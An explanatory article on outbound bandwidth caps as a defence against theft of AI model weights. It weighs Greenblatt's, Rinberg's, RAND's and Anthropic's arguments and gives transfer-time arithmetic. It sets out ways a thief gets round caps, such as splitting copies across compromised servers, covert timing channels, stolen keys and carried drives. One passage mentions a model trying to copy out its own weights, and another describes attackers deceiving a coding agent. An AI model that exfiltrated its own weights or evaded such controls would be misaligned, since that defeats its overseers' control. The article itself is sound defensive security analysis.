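# How much time limits on outbound bandwidth buy against capable thieves of AI model weights

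## What a bandwidth cap does and what lead time means

A bandwidth cap on model weights slows theft by limiting how much data can leave the computers where an AI company keeps its models. Someone who breaks in can still start copying a model, but the copy leaves slowly, which gives the company more time to notice and cut the connection. Security experts disagree about how much that extra time helps against the most capable thieves. The American research organisation RAND interviewed about thirty specialists for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Some thought limits on outbound data were extremely useful and caused legitimate users little trouble, while others thought they were ineffective and impossible to impose without badly hurting normal service.

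### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A language model applies a fixed scheme of arithmetic, its architecture, to billions or trillions of these numbers, and training adjusts them until the model answers questions usefully. The finished file is therefore the product of most of the developer's spending on data, research and computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

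Using the file costs very little by comparison. RAND lists only two other things a thief needs. One is enough hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, averaging about three quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, which a thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

The developer also loses control over how a stolen copy is used. Customers normally reach a closed model through the company's servers, where the company can screen requests, keep logs and ban abusers. Those safeguards don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove that behaviour with further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry much the same risks as openly published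 weights, possibly with none of the mitigations, and the thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards caution.

According to the same report, there was no known, publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press accounts about models from Meta and Mistral. The argument over caps therefore has to rely on evidence from other kinds of break-ins.

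Weights differ from other secrets in their size, which is roughly the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the storage each one takes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes (TB) at one byte per parameter, or 1.4 TB at half a byte, a common compact format. In the discussion under Rinberg's *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a commenter estimated that current frontier models are between 1 and 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed.

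Most things that spies steal are far smaller than model weights. A set of emails or a company's source code can slip out inside ordinary traffic, and a limit tight enough to prevent that would also stop everyone else from working. The weights are unusual even within an AI company, since RAND notes that an engineer could carry the architecture out in their head. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques behind a model also lack a natural "size defense".

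### The cap and its boundary

An egress cap is an enforced limit on how much data may leave a defined set of machines per unit of time ("egress" means outbound traffic). Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB over its network, whatever method they used. Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea at length in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He pointed out that such a limit could hold even if an attacker had taken over every server running the model, because it can be enforced on the cable instead of on the servers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since put a preliminary version into use.

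The capped boundary encloses the machines and links to which the cap applies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft, gives a detailed design for one. It puts every system that needs direct access to the weights into a "Weight Enclave", a closed subnetwork inside a single building, where staff train the model, run it and study its internals. They do most other work on a wider network outside the enclave, and that wider network has no connection to the internet. Hardware on the enclave's outbound links fixes the maximum rate. Anything too big to send at that rate, such as a full copy of a model going to another site, has to leave on encrypted physical media, which the cap does not cover.

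An intruder who controls a machine's software can usually switch off a limit that the same software enforces. RAND therefore asks for hardware-enforced limits on output rate, but only in its two highest grades of defence.

While a model is in use, its developer must set the cap high enough to let the answers out, which Rinberg calls the main difficulty with the approach. The cap covers only outbound data, so users' questions and documents do not count toward it. Thiergart and colleagues write that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that the developer needs some other control where this assumption fails.

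### Transfer time

Transfer time is how long a thief needs to move a usable copy of the weights across the capped boundary. It depends on three quantities:

**transfer time = effective size ÷ (attacker's share × cap)**

The effective size is the amount of data the thief has to move, which may be less than the original file if the thief can shrink it first. The attacker's share is the fraction of the permitted outbound traffic that the thief can use. The cap is the total data the boundary lets through per day or per second.

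A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits. Copying it over an open link of 100 gigabits per second, a fast but ordinary data-centre connection, takes 80 seconds. If outbound traffic is capped at 100 GB a day, a thief who uses the whole allowance, leaving nothing for customers, needs 10 days, which is more than 10,000 times as long. Spread evenly over the day, the cap is about 9 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections.

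The thief's share of the traffic and the size of the file matter as much as the cap does. A thief who dares to use only a tenth of the traffic needs 100 days for the same file. A thief who first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size and uses all the traffic needs 2.5 days. A model as large as Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 days at full share. If the developer's business requires a looser cap, the time falls in proportion. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a time of about one day for a 1 TB model in a facility whose daily traffic is also around 1 TB.

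The cap in the formula has to be the total over every link the thief can use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own cap of 100 GB a day, with no limit on their combined traffic, the whole terabyte would be out in under a minute and a half.

It also matters whether the cap is a daily budget or a speed limit. With a budget of 100 GB a day on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, a thief can take the day's allowance in eight seconds. Ten daily bursts would move 1 TB in nine days, compared with ten days under an equivalent speed limit. More importantly, the thief would be active for only a few seconds a day instead of around the clock, which gives defenders less time to catch the transfer, although a burst at full line speed is also much easier to spot.

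### Lead time, dwell time and response time

Lead time is the extra time a cap gives defenders between the start of a theft and its completion. In the example it is 10 days minus 80 seconds, which is practically the same as the capped transfer time. The two differ noticeably only if the theft would have been slow without the cap.

Dwell time is the time an intruder spends inside a network before anyone discovers them. It starts at the break-in, while transfer time starts when copying begins. Response time runs from the first alarm until the outflow stops.

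Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network on 1 March, spends six months learning its layout, and begins copying the 1 TB model on 1 September, using the full 100 GB daily cap. The copy will be complete on 11 September. If an alarm goes off on 7 September, dwell time is a little over six months, but the defenders still have four days to stop the copying. If they need two days to find the channel and close it, the thief leaves with 800 GB and no complete model. If they need five, the thief finishes a day before they close it. A long dwell time therefore does not defeat a cap by itself, but it may give the intruder months to learn where the alarms are. RAND writes that most advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders, often state-backed, who settle quietly into a network) last for years before discovery.

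Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues sort thefts into three categories by speed. A fast theft is over before any human can step in. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team a chance to stop it. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the stolen model may no longer be worth having. In a later post, Rinberg expects a cap only to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones. Monitoring and response then have to slow the thief further or catch them.

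Thiergart and colleagues describe a hardware limit that prevents the theft of weights even when nobody detects the attempt. This works only if the limit is so low that the copy would arrive too late to matter. For the theft of a 1 TB model to take a full year, the cap must be about 2.7 GB a day, assuming the thief uses the whole allowance. How close a developer can get to that cap depends on how much output the model has to deliver.

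However low it is set, a bandwidth cap limits only how much data can leave the network in a given time. It does not keep an intruder out or stop one who has got in from running the model there, a danger that Greenblatt acknowledges but judges considerably less bad than losing the weights. If nobody notices a theft during the 10 days it takes under the cap, the thief has a full copy of the weights, just as they would after 80 seconds without a cap, and nobody can call the copy back.

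### Which attackers count as capable

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, the standard of defence that would probably stop attackers in that class.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
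| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-level institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

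RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most of these operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. The group behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

The capable attackers in the dispute over caps are mainly state intelligence services and state-backed hacking groups, which are in the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top countries can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so an AI company cannot treat an OC4 attack as a remote possibility.

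Recruited insiders belong with them, although the table doesn't classify them that way. RAND puts insiders in the third class alongside crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment. It says these insiders have significant access but far less money and expertise than the syndicates. An employee working for a foreign service has the access and can get the money and expertise from the service. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), states are already trying to recruit existing staff and to get their own people hired for remote jobs under false pretences.

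The newest threat comes from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes attackers who built a control system around a commercial AI coding agent and falsely told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. RAND classifies attackers by number of people and months of work, which become a poorer guide to what an attacker can do as agents take over more of the labour. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a distinct kind of insider. The arithmetic of the cap is the same for a model as for a human thief, but the model starts inside the boundary, so it does not need to break in.

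## The case that caps turn minutes into weeks

Supporters of caps start by comparing the size of a model's weights with the size of everything the model will write for users before a better one replaces it. If the two are about equal, a developer can serve every customer without ever sending out enough data to hold a copy of the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, who set out this argument for Redwood Research in February 2024, thinks the two sizes may well be close for a company's most powerful model.

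That claim is stronger than the one about weeks, because a cap on the lifetime total would stop a theft over the network no matter how long the thief waited. Slowing the theft is the fallback for a developer whose model outputs many times its own size in data, and Anthropic and Rinberg later took up that approach.

### Total output against the size of the model

Greenblatt argues that a company expecting its best model to process vastly more text in use than in training would do better to spend its money on training a stronger model. He therefore expects the amount of text processed in use to be at most a hundred times the amount used in training, and perhaps smaller than it. The amount of training text depends on the size of the model. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the most productive split of a training budget between data and model size, a developer trains on about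 20 tokens per parameter.

These ratios alone don't make the two amounts equal. Suppose a model writes as many tokens over its life as it read in training, or 20 per parameter. At two bytes per token, that text takes up 40 bytes per parameter, while each parameter takes up one byte. Greenblatt closes the gap mostly by compressing the text. In his optimistic case, each token shrinks to a tenth of a bit, so 20 tokens take up two bits, a quarter of the size of one parameter. But if the model writes a hundred times as much, the compressed text is 25 times the size of the weights. He calls the ratio of generated tokens to parameters the main source of uncertainty in the proposal.

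Models take in far more data than they put out, which somewhat strengthens the case for caps because prompts are inbound and don't count toward an outbound limit. In *text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg looked at how about 20 colleagues in AI safety used models and estimated that roughly 20 times as much data went in as came out.

Greenblatt made the comparison for GPT-6, which was two generations away when he wrote. He assumed that GPT-4 takes up 1 TB and that each generation has ten times as many parameters, which makes GPT-6 a 100 TB file. He then imagined it writing a short, 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people. At a tenth of a bit per token, the books come to 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

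The comparison looks weaker on more recent estimates. If frontier models are between 1 and 10 TB, as the commenter under Rinberg's post estimated, the same 8 billion books would take up at least as much space as the model. Greenblatt also used a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to estimate about 200 trillion tokens for GPT-6 over six months. The commenter estimated that Google's models together were writing about 100 trillion tokens a month by July 2025. That figure covers many models, and only the most valuable model's output matters for this argument, but traffic has clearly grown faster than file sizes.

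The argument also applies only to a company's best model. Developers build cheaper models to generate enormous amounts of text, and Greenblatt concedes that his scheme would protect those models less well or at greater expense.

### Compressing the replies

The compression relies on a second, weaker model whose theft the developer can tolerate. In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs in an inner data centre behind the cap. Copies of the weak model run both there and in an outer data centre that serves customers. Once the strong model has written a reply, the inner site encodes it with arithmetic coding, which uses almost no bits for words the weak model would have predicted and more for words it would not. The outer site has the same weak model, so it can decode the reply and send the customer the original text.

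For Greenblatt's post, Fabien Roger tested the idea on Pythia, a family of small open models. He trained a larger model to answer questions and a smaller one to imitate it. Using the smaller model's predictions, the larger model's answers could be compressed to less than one bit per token. Greenblatt thinks the method is unlikely to get below a tenth of a bit, which is about his optimistic case, without further measures such as training the larger model to write what the smaller one expects.

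A developer can also keep some text from crossing the boundary. If the model drafts several answers and picks one, only the chosen answer has to leave. The model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside too. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in a neighbouring facility with its own cap.

Greenblatt also suggests a defense against a thief who copies the model piece by piece. A developer can regularly reshuffle the order of the model's neurons without changing its answers, so that pieces copied in different weeks no longer fit together. The thief then has to either sort each piece back into a standard order before sending it, which is hard to do quietly, or send substantially more data.

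### Counting bits on a wire

Most security monitoring has to tell malicious activity from ordinary activity, and a skilled intruder can imitate the ordinary kind. Enforcing a cap only requires counting bits. Rinberg cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's maxim that "complexity is the worst enemy of security", and writes that a developer should be able to enforce a cap with fewer than 200 lines of code, or with a wire that can't carry more than the cap allows. Engineers can check something that small thoroughly.

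Greenblatt sketches a building designed around counting the data that leaves it. It has thick concrete walls, a metal screen against radio signals, and a single entrance for everything, including power and data cables. Splitters on the outbound fibre feed several independent counters. Some use chips from an unusual manufacturing process, in case an attacker has planted a flaw in the ordinary ones, and they show their readings on displays with no internet connection. Even if every counter fails, the cable is too slow to carry the whole model out quickly. Nothing physical leaves the building except people, whom guards search. Maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch one another.

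The count of outbound data has to include information sent covertly. A thief could, for example, encode information in the timing of messages without adding any bits to them. Greenblatt expects a careful developer to keep such leaks negligible, although that may require preventing the attacker from controlling the computers that run the cable.

If all this works, a thief has to attack the building itself, for example by drilling through a wall or smuggling out a storage device. Greenblatt, the idea's best-known advocate, would count that as a big win, but he sees only about a 25% chance that caps can achieve it fairly cheaply. He gives about 60% to a weaker claim, that compressing replies and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He writes that he is not a security expert, that he had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject, and that no specialist had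 reviewed the post.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic deployed a cap when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the cap as one of more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others follow practices that security-conscious companies already used, but Anthropic called the cap "experimental".

The cap works alongside security systems that can block unusual outbound traffic, so a thief who wants to avoid notice has to copy slowly enough to blend in, and the theft takes longer. Anthropic described the controls as "preliminary" but expects to lower the limits "over time" until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone notices, even after significantly compromising Anthropic's other systems. It gave no figure for the limits or for how long a theft would take under them, so outsiders can't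 calculate the transfer time.

The company did report that preparing to cap outbound traffic had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its engineers first had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why. That benefit doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it should also help against the theft of smaller secrets, which the cap itself can't stop.

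Anthropic designed the whole set of protections against criminal gangs, hacktivists, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state-backed hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. These exclusions cover most of what attackers in RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories would do.

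Anthropic's explanation for leaving them out has changed. In 2025 it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Neither statement is specifically about the cap, which could still slow a state's hackers after other defences had failed. But Anthropic, the developer that has written publicly about running a cap, has not claimed that it would hold them off for long enough.

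By late 2026, Anthropic had tightened the network around its bandwidth cap more visibly than the cap itself. In a company-wide security effort that began in April, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Restricting where data can go makes it easier to cap how much leaves, because there are fewer open routes to measure.

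Anthropic still listed bandwidth limits among its controls in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second risk report, adds that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten listed controls without identifying which six. The company still put state attackers with novel methods out of scope and wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It also warned that it was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. This complicates Greenblatt's single guarded entrance in practice, because every site that holds a copy of the weights needs its own cap. Anthropic was already selling Claude Opus 4.6 through three outside cloud platforms as well as its own service.

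Anthropic sees caps as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a small prototype of one, with a few restricted lines for remote access. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of this project from May to September and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical security that isolated environments would also need.

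### The theft that outruns the alarm

A thief usually has to trade speed against stealth. Copying faster makes detection more likely, and the defender can then save whatever has not yet left. This trade-off doesn't apply to model weights on an uncapped link. If the whole file takes 80 seconds to copy, an alarm in the second minute comes too late for anyone to stop the theft. Rinberg considers this the main reason to have a cap, because no improvement in human response can prevent a theft that fast.

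In Rinberg's three categories, the cap moves such a theft from fast to intermediate, whatever the thief controls inside the boundary. Making it slow requires monitoring that forces the thief to use only a small part of the traffic. Rinberg's example of a slow theft lasts two years. With a 1 TB model and a cap of 1 TB a day, monitoring would have to limit the thief to about 1/730 of the permitted traffic to make the theft take that long.

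The cap therefore only has to delay a capable attacker long enough for other defences to act, and supporters can accept that those defences will sometimes be slow. Rinberg speculates that a cap could help even if a state physically seized a data centre. If the chips were in tamper-proof casings that destroyed them when opened, the cap would give the owner time to retake the building. He adds that this is probably wrong in some way, since a state might find a way past the casings.

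### How many days a cap buys

Rinberg's own estimates imply a delay much shorter than weeks. He estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB. If the cap equals normal traffic and the thief uses all of it, copying the model takes about a day.

The 1 TB estimate is rough, and its derivation contains an arithmetic error. Rinberg starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He multiplies by two bytes per token and gets 500 GB, but the correct figure is 2 TB. He then assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With the multiplication corrected, OpenAI's output would be 4 TB a day, and the theft would take six hours. But he acknowledges that half is probably too high. At the 10% that the commenter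 infers from OpenRouter's figures, the corrected total is 0.8 TB a day, close to his original estimate.

The same commenter also estimated the traffic of a single data centre, which is closer to what a cap would cover. Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, its models produced about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB per site if it had ten sites. Usage had doubled in the previous two months, and eight more months at that pace would multiply it by 16. The commenter settled on a range of 1 to 10 TB for each data centre's daily output, and the same range for the size of a model. With a cap set at that output, copying out the model would take between 2.4 hours, for a 1 TB model at the busiest site, and 10 days, for a 10 TB model at the quietest. A thief who had broken into several sites holding the same model could finish sooner by copying a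 different part from each.

Compressing the replies sent to customers lets the developer lower the cap without cutting anyone off. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much the replies could be compressed. The times below assume a 1 TB model, 1 TB of replies a day before compression, and a thief who uses the whole allowance.

| What the developer does to replies | Size after compression | Time to copy the model |
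|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1 day |
| Compresses them with a general language model | 18% | about 5 days |
| Compresses them with a model tuned to the topic | 9% | about 10 days |
| Has the model rewrite them tersely, then compresses them | 3–4% | about 20 days |
| Sends ten yes/no answers in place of each reply | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days, if it always worked |

The 5-day and 10-day figures come from real conversations between users and chatbots. Customers would receive exactly the text the model wrote. The researchers grouped the conversations by topic and trained a small add-on to the compressing model for each of ten topics. Having a program choose the add-on from the user's prompt alone worked almost as well as always using the right one.

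Decoding still poses an engineering problem, because it works only if both sites compute identical predictions. Ordinary software for running models doesn't guarantee this, since it can introduce tiny rounding differences.

The 20-day figure, which Rinberg rounds down, comes from competition mathematics and short programming tasks. Asking for a terse rewrite shortened the answers to about a quarter of their length. A customer who wanted a patient explanation would notice the difference, and the researchers did not test the shortened answers for clarity or teaching value.

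The 250-day figure depends on a method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model at the outer site attempts the customer's problem, then generates ten yes/no questions about its attempt. The strong model answers each with a single bit, and the small model revises its work. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the inner site can run its own copy of the small model to predict them.

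On the easier tests, this corrected between 23% and 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong but the strong model could solve. On the harder tests, it corrected between 7% and 38%. Those results may overstate how well the method works, since the strong model had the correct answer when it replied. On one set of competition problems, the small model did slightly better by answering its own questions. Rinberg writes that the scheme is not ready for production.

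Partial success helps less than the table might suggest, because the failures take up most of the bandwidth. Suppose the method works for half of all replies and the other half are sent in full, compressed to 9% of their original size. Replies then average 4.7% of their original size, and the theft takes about 21 days. Even if the method worked for nine replies in ten, the theft would take only about 80 days.

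All these times assume that the thief takes every permitted bit. Another commenter asked whether someone at OpenAI would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed that a thief is unlikely to take over all the traffic, and a smaller share would lengthen the times in proportion. How much a thief could take, for instance by hiding data in ordinary replies, is a separate question.

Other adjustments shorten the times. A developer has to leave room for busy hours, and a cap set at twice the average traffic halves every figure in the table. It also leaves spare capacity that a thief could use without delaying customers, although a meter would still record the extra traffic. Rinberg expects the necessary margin to be modest, since some rate limiters allow short bursts while holding the daily total fixed. A thief can also compress the weights, though Rinberg argues that they shrink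 less than text does.

For a model that serves the public, a cap makes theft take weeks only if developers make compression reliable, which they have yet to do, or if the thief is afraid to use most of the bandwidth. The cap alone lengthens the theft from 80 seconds to somewhere between a few hours and ten days.

### Sites with few customers

A developer can't set the cap below a site's legitimate output, so a much tighter cap requires less output. The 20 or so colleagues in Rinberg's estimate received about 5 GB a week between them, including the work of AI agents. A research site with 1,000 such users would send out about 36 GB a day. At that cap, a 1 TB model would take 28 days to steal and a 10 TB model 280 days, without any compression. If compression cut the replies to a tenth of their size and the developer lowered the cap to match, the 1 TB model would take 280 days and the 10 TB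 model more than seven years.

Low traffic slows a thief only if the file being stolen is large. Rinberg also considers a team that runs a public model with a private adapter, a small file of adjustments that customises the model and is often 10 to 200 MB. At the team's traffic of 0.7 GB a day, a thief could take the adapter in between 20 minutes and 8 hours.

In their draft SL5 standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues rely on low traffic. They mainly consider a company close to automating its own AI research. At that stage, they argue, a model's value comes more from the research it does in-house than from sales to customers. The weights can then sit in a small enclave used only by the company's own staff and systems, with a physical limit on the enclave's outbound links. Any copy that got through would reach only the wider company network, which has no connection to the internet.

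The draft gives no single number for the limit. Each developer sets the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, low enough to make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales". A larger model allows a looser limit. For a theft to take a year, the cap would be 27 GB a day for a 10 TB model and 2.7 GB a day for a 1 TB model.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within such a limit. Systems that need large amounts of data from the model can move inside the enclave. Programs there can strip out the model's reasoning, combine results, and send on only what someone needs. The strong model could also just outline an experiment and leave less capable models outside to run it. These measures are simpler than the yes/no scheme, and they suit research better than they suit a public chatbot, whose customers expect the full reply.

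Under this arrangement, no network may directly connect two enclaves, which might be unworkable for companies that spread a training run across several sites. The draft raises the possibility of carrying updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives, but it calls this speculative and lists distributed training among its open questions.

A tight cap also protects a model only while the developer keeps it in-house. To sell the model widely, the developer has to put copies of the weights at sites with enough bandwidth to serve customers, and a thief can steal them there instead. The 1 TB model that would take 28 days to steal from the research site would take one day to steal from a site that sends out 1 TB of replies a day.

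## The case that capable attackers make the delay worth little

A thief who can reach both of those sites will copy the model from the one that takes a day, so the 28-day delay at the other won't protect it. Sceptics argue that a capable attacker likewise picks the quickest or safest way to steal a model, so slowing one route helps only if the others are slower or riskier.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a broader version of this view. He calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. They point out that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Brundage finds the position reasonable but rejects it.

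RAND recommends limiting output, but some of the specialists it interviewed, whom it doesn't name, objected that such limits are ineffective and that they severely harm legitimate use.

### The quickest route sets the delay

Suppose a cap makes copying a model over the network take 30 days, compared with 80 seconds on an open link. An employee with access to the machines could instead copy the weights onto a drive and carry it out at the end of an eight-hour shift. The cap then delays the theft by eight hours. Tightening it until the network copy takes 300 days adds nothing. In general:

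**real lead time = time by the quickest route with the cap − time by the quickest route without it**

A stolen encryption key can reduce the lead time to zero if the thief already has an encrypted backup of the model, taken from a server outside the capped boundary. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so sending it out under a cap of 100 GB a day would take about 28 millionths of a second. If every encrypted copy is inside the boundary, the key doesn't help the thief avoid the cap, because the encrypted file is as big as the original.

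| Routes open to the thief | Quickest without the cap | Quickest with the cap | Real lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 80 seconds | 30 days | About 30 days |
| Network or a drive | 80 seconds | 8 hours | About 8 hours |
| Network, a drive, or a key to a backup the thief already has | Seconds | Seconds | None |

The thief may need months to recruit an employee to carry the weights out on a drive. Those months don't count as lead time, because there is no transfer yet for defenders to interrupt. Defenders might still catch the recruiter, but the bandwidth cap wouldn't help them. An operation with hundreds of specialists can also prepare several routes at once and use whichever is ready first.

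### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and says attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight are probably beyond criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for state operations. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

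The table lists RAND's nine categories. A cap's effect on each depends on where thieves find the weights and how they get the copy out.

| Category | Vectors | Effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Slows the copy once the thief is inside |
| Stealing or misusing logins | 4 | Slows the copy, unless the login opens one stored elsewhere |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Slows the copy once the thief is inside |
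| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | None if a less secure copy lies outside the boundary |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Varies; a thief can imitate a model from its answers without taking the weights |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | None on data that leaks as radio signals or sound |
| Physical access | 7 | None if a drive leaves the building |
| Supply chain | 3 | None if a supplier holds its own copy |
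| Recruiting or coercing people | 5 | Slows a copy sent over the network, but not one carried out |

The total of 38 methods makes caps look easier to avoid than they are, because many of the methods only get an intruder into the network. An intruder who uses a stolen password or an unknown software flaw still has to get terabytes out. If every copy of the weights is inside the boundary, the capped link may be the only way to do that remotely. The sceptics' minimum applies only to complete routes, from the break-in to a usable copy elsewhere, and there are fewer of those.

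Stuxnet, one of Brundage's examples of how hard security is, has a similar limitation. Israel and the United States used this malicious program to sabotage Iran's closely guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in an operation that reportedly cost around a billion dollars. The operation shows that states can get a small program into a protected site, but a weight thief has to get a very large file out.

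### Where RAND ranks limits on outflow

RAND (2024) names eight urgent priorities for AI companies, most of which it considers feasible within about a year:

- write a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights
- keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights
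- set up programmes against insider threats
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside experts to stage realistic attacks
- adopt confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the chip while the model runs

RAND puts "physical bandwidth limitations" in a separate list of measures against the most capable attackers, along with special hardware for storing weights and completely isolated networks. It thinks such measures could take around five years to develop and deploy, so it advises companies to start soon. Sceptics can therefore cite RAND to argue for doing other things first, but not for rejecting bandwidth caps.

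One of RAND's urgent measures, hardening the interfaces, also includes limits on output. One option is an environment where researchers can run any code they like on the weights but can take out only a small amount of data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For SL4, RAND calls for a hardware limit on the total across all connections and suggests 5% a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, since rounded weights or only part of the model may be enough. Taking a tenth would still require two years.

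A limit that tight would rule out most public services. For a 1 TB model, 5% is 50 GB a year. A service sending out 1 TB a day, Rinberg's estimate for OpenAI, would use that up in 72 minutes. For a 10 TB model, the allowance would last 12 hours. This supports the objection about legitimate use, at least for models sold to the public. RAND says the 5% figure needs more research.

Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, has continued to recommend limits as one measure among many. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) lists "throughput rate limits" among the defences against a company's own staff, alongside vetted interfaces and isolated networks. Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

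### What the same effort could do elsewhere

Even a bandwidth cap that works takes money and staff that a company could use to reduce the number of people and systems that can reach the weights. Reducing access would make several kinds of theft harder at once, including carrying the weights out on drives and using stolen logins. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

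Security teams are small enough that it matters whether they spend their time on a bandwidth cap. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. RAND's model of an SL3 company has a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. A cap that occupied four people on a team of 24 for a year would use a sixth of the team's time.

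But the two aims don't always compete. RAND recommends restricted interfaces, including some with output limits, partly because they let companies improve security without shutting out as many researchers. Anthropic introduced its cap alongside a rule that employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and that approval expires automatically. The objection is most persuasive for a company that still has stray copies of the weights or hundreds of people with access to them. RAND generally advises companies to finish the basics before moving up a security level, but to start slow projects early if they need to climb several levels within a few years.

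### False assurance

The precise number that a bandwidth cap gives managers can mislead them. If they hear that stealing the model takes 30 days, they may put off hiring guards or searching for stray copies, even though the 30 days apply only to theft over the network. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to hold if all the others fail. A cap can be one of those layers against a thief on the network, but it does not protect a copy outside the boundary.

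Outsiders also lack a good standard for judging whether a company has counted every route. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, concludes that the most widely used security standards were not designed for training frontier models, so companies have to adapt ordinary data-centre rules or improvise their own. The standards also give too little coverage to checkpoints, the saved states that allow a training run to resume after a failure. A checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a company that overlooks where its checkpoints are stored could base an otherwise correct calculation of the transfer time on the wrong machines.

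Commercial incentives make complacency more likely. Brundage notes that a company may lose neither money nor reputation over a theft the public never hears about, so it has little reason to question a reassuring estimate of how long a theft would take. But Anthropic found that work on its bandwidth cap improved its understanding of where data was going, so a cap need not make a company complacent. A company can also reduce the risk by estimating the time for every route it knows of, not only the capped one.

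### The cost of running a cap

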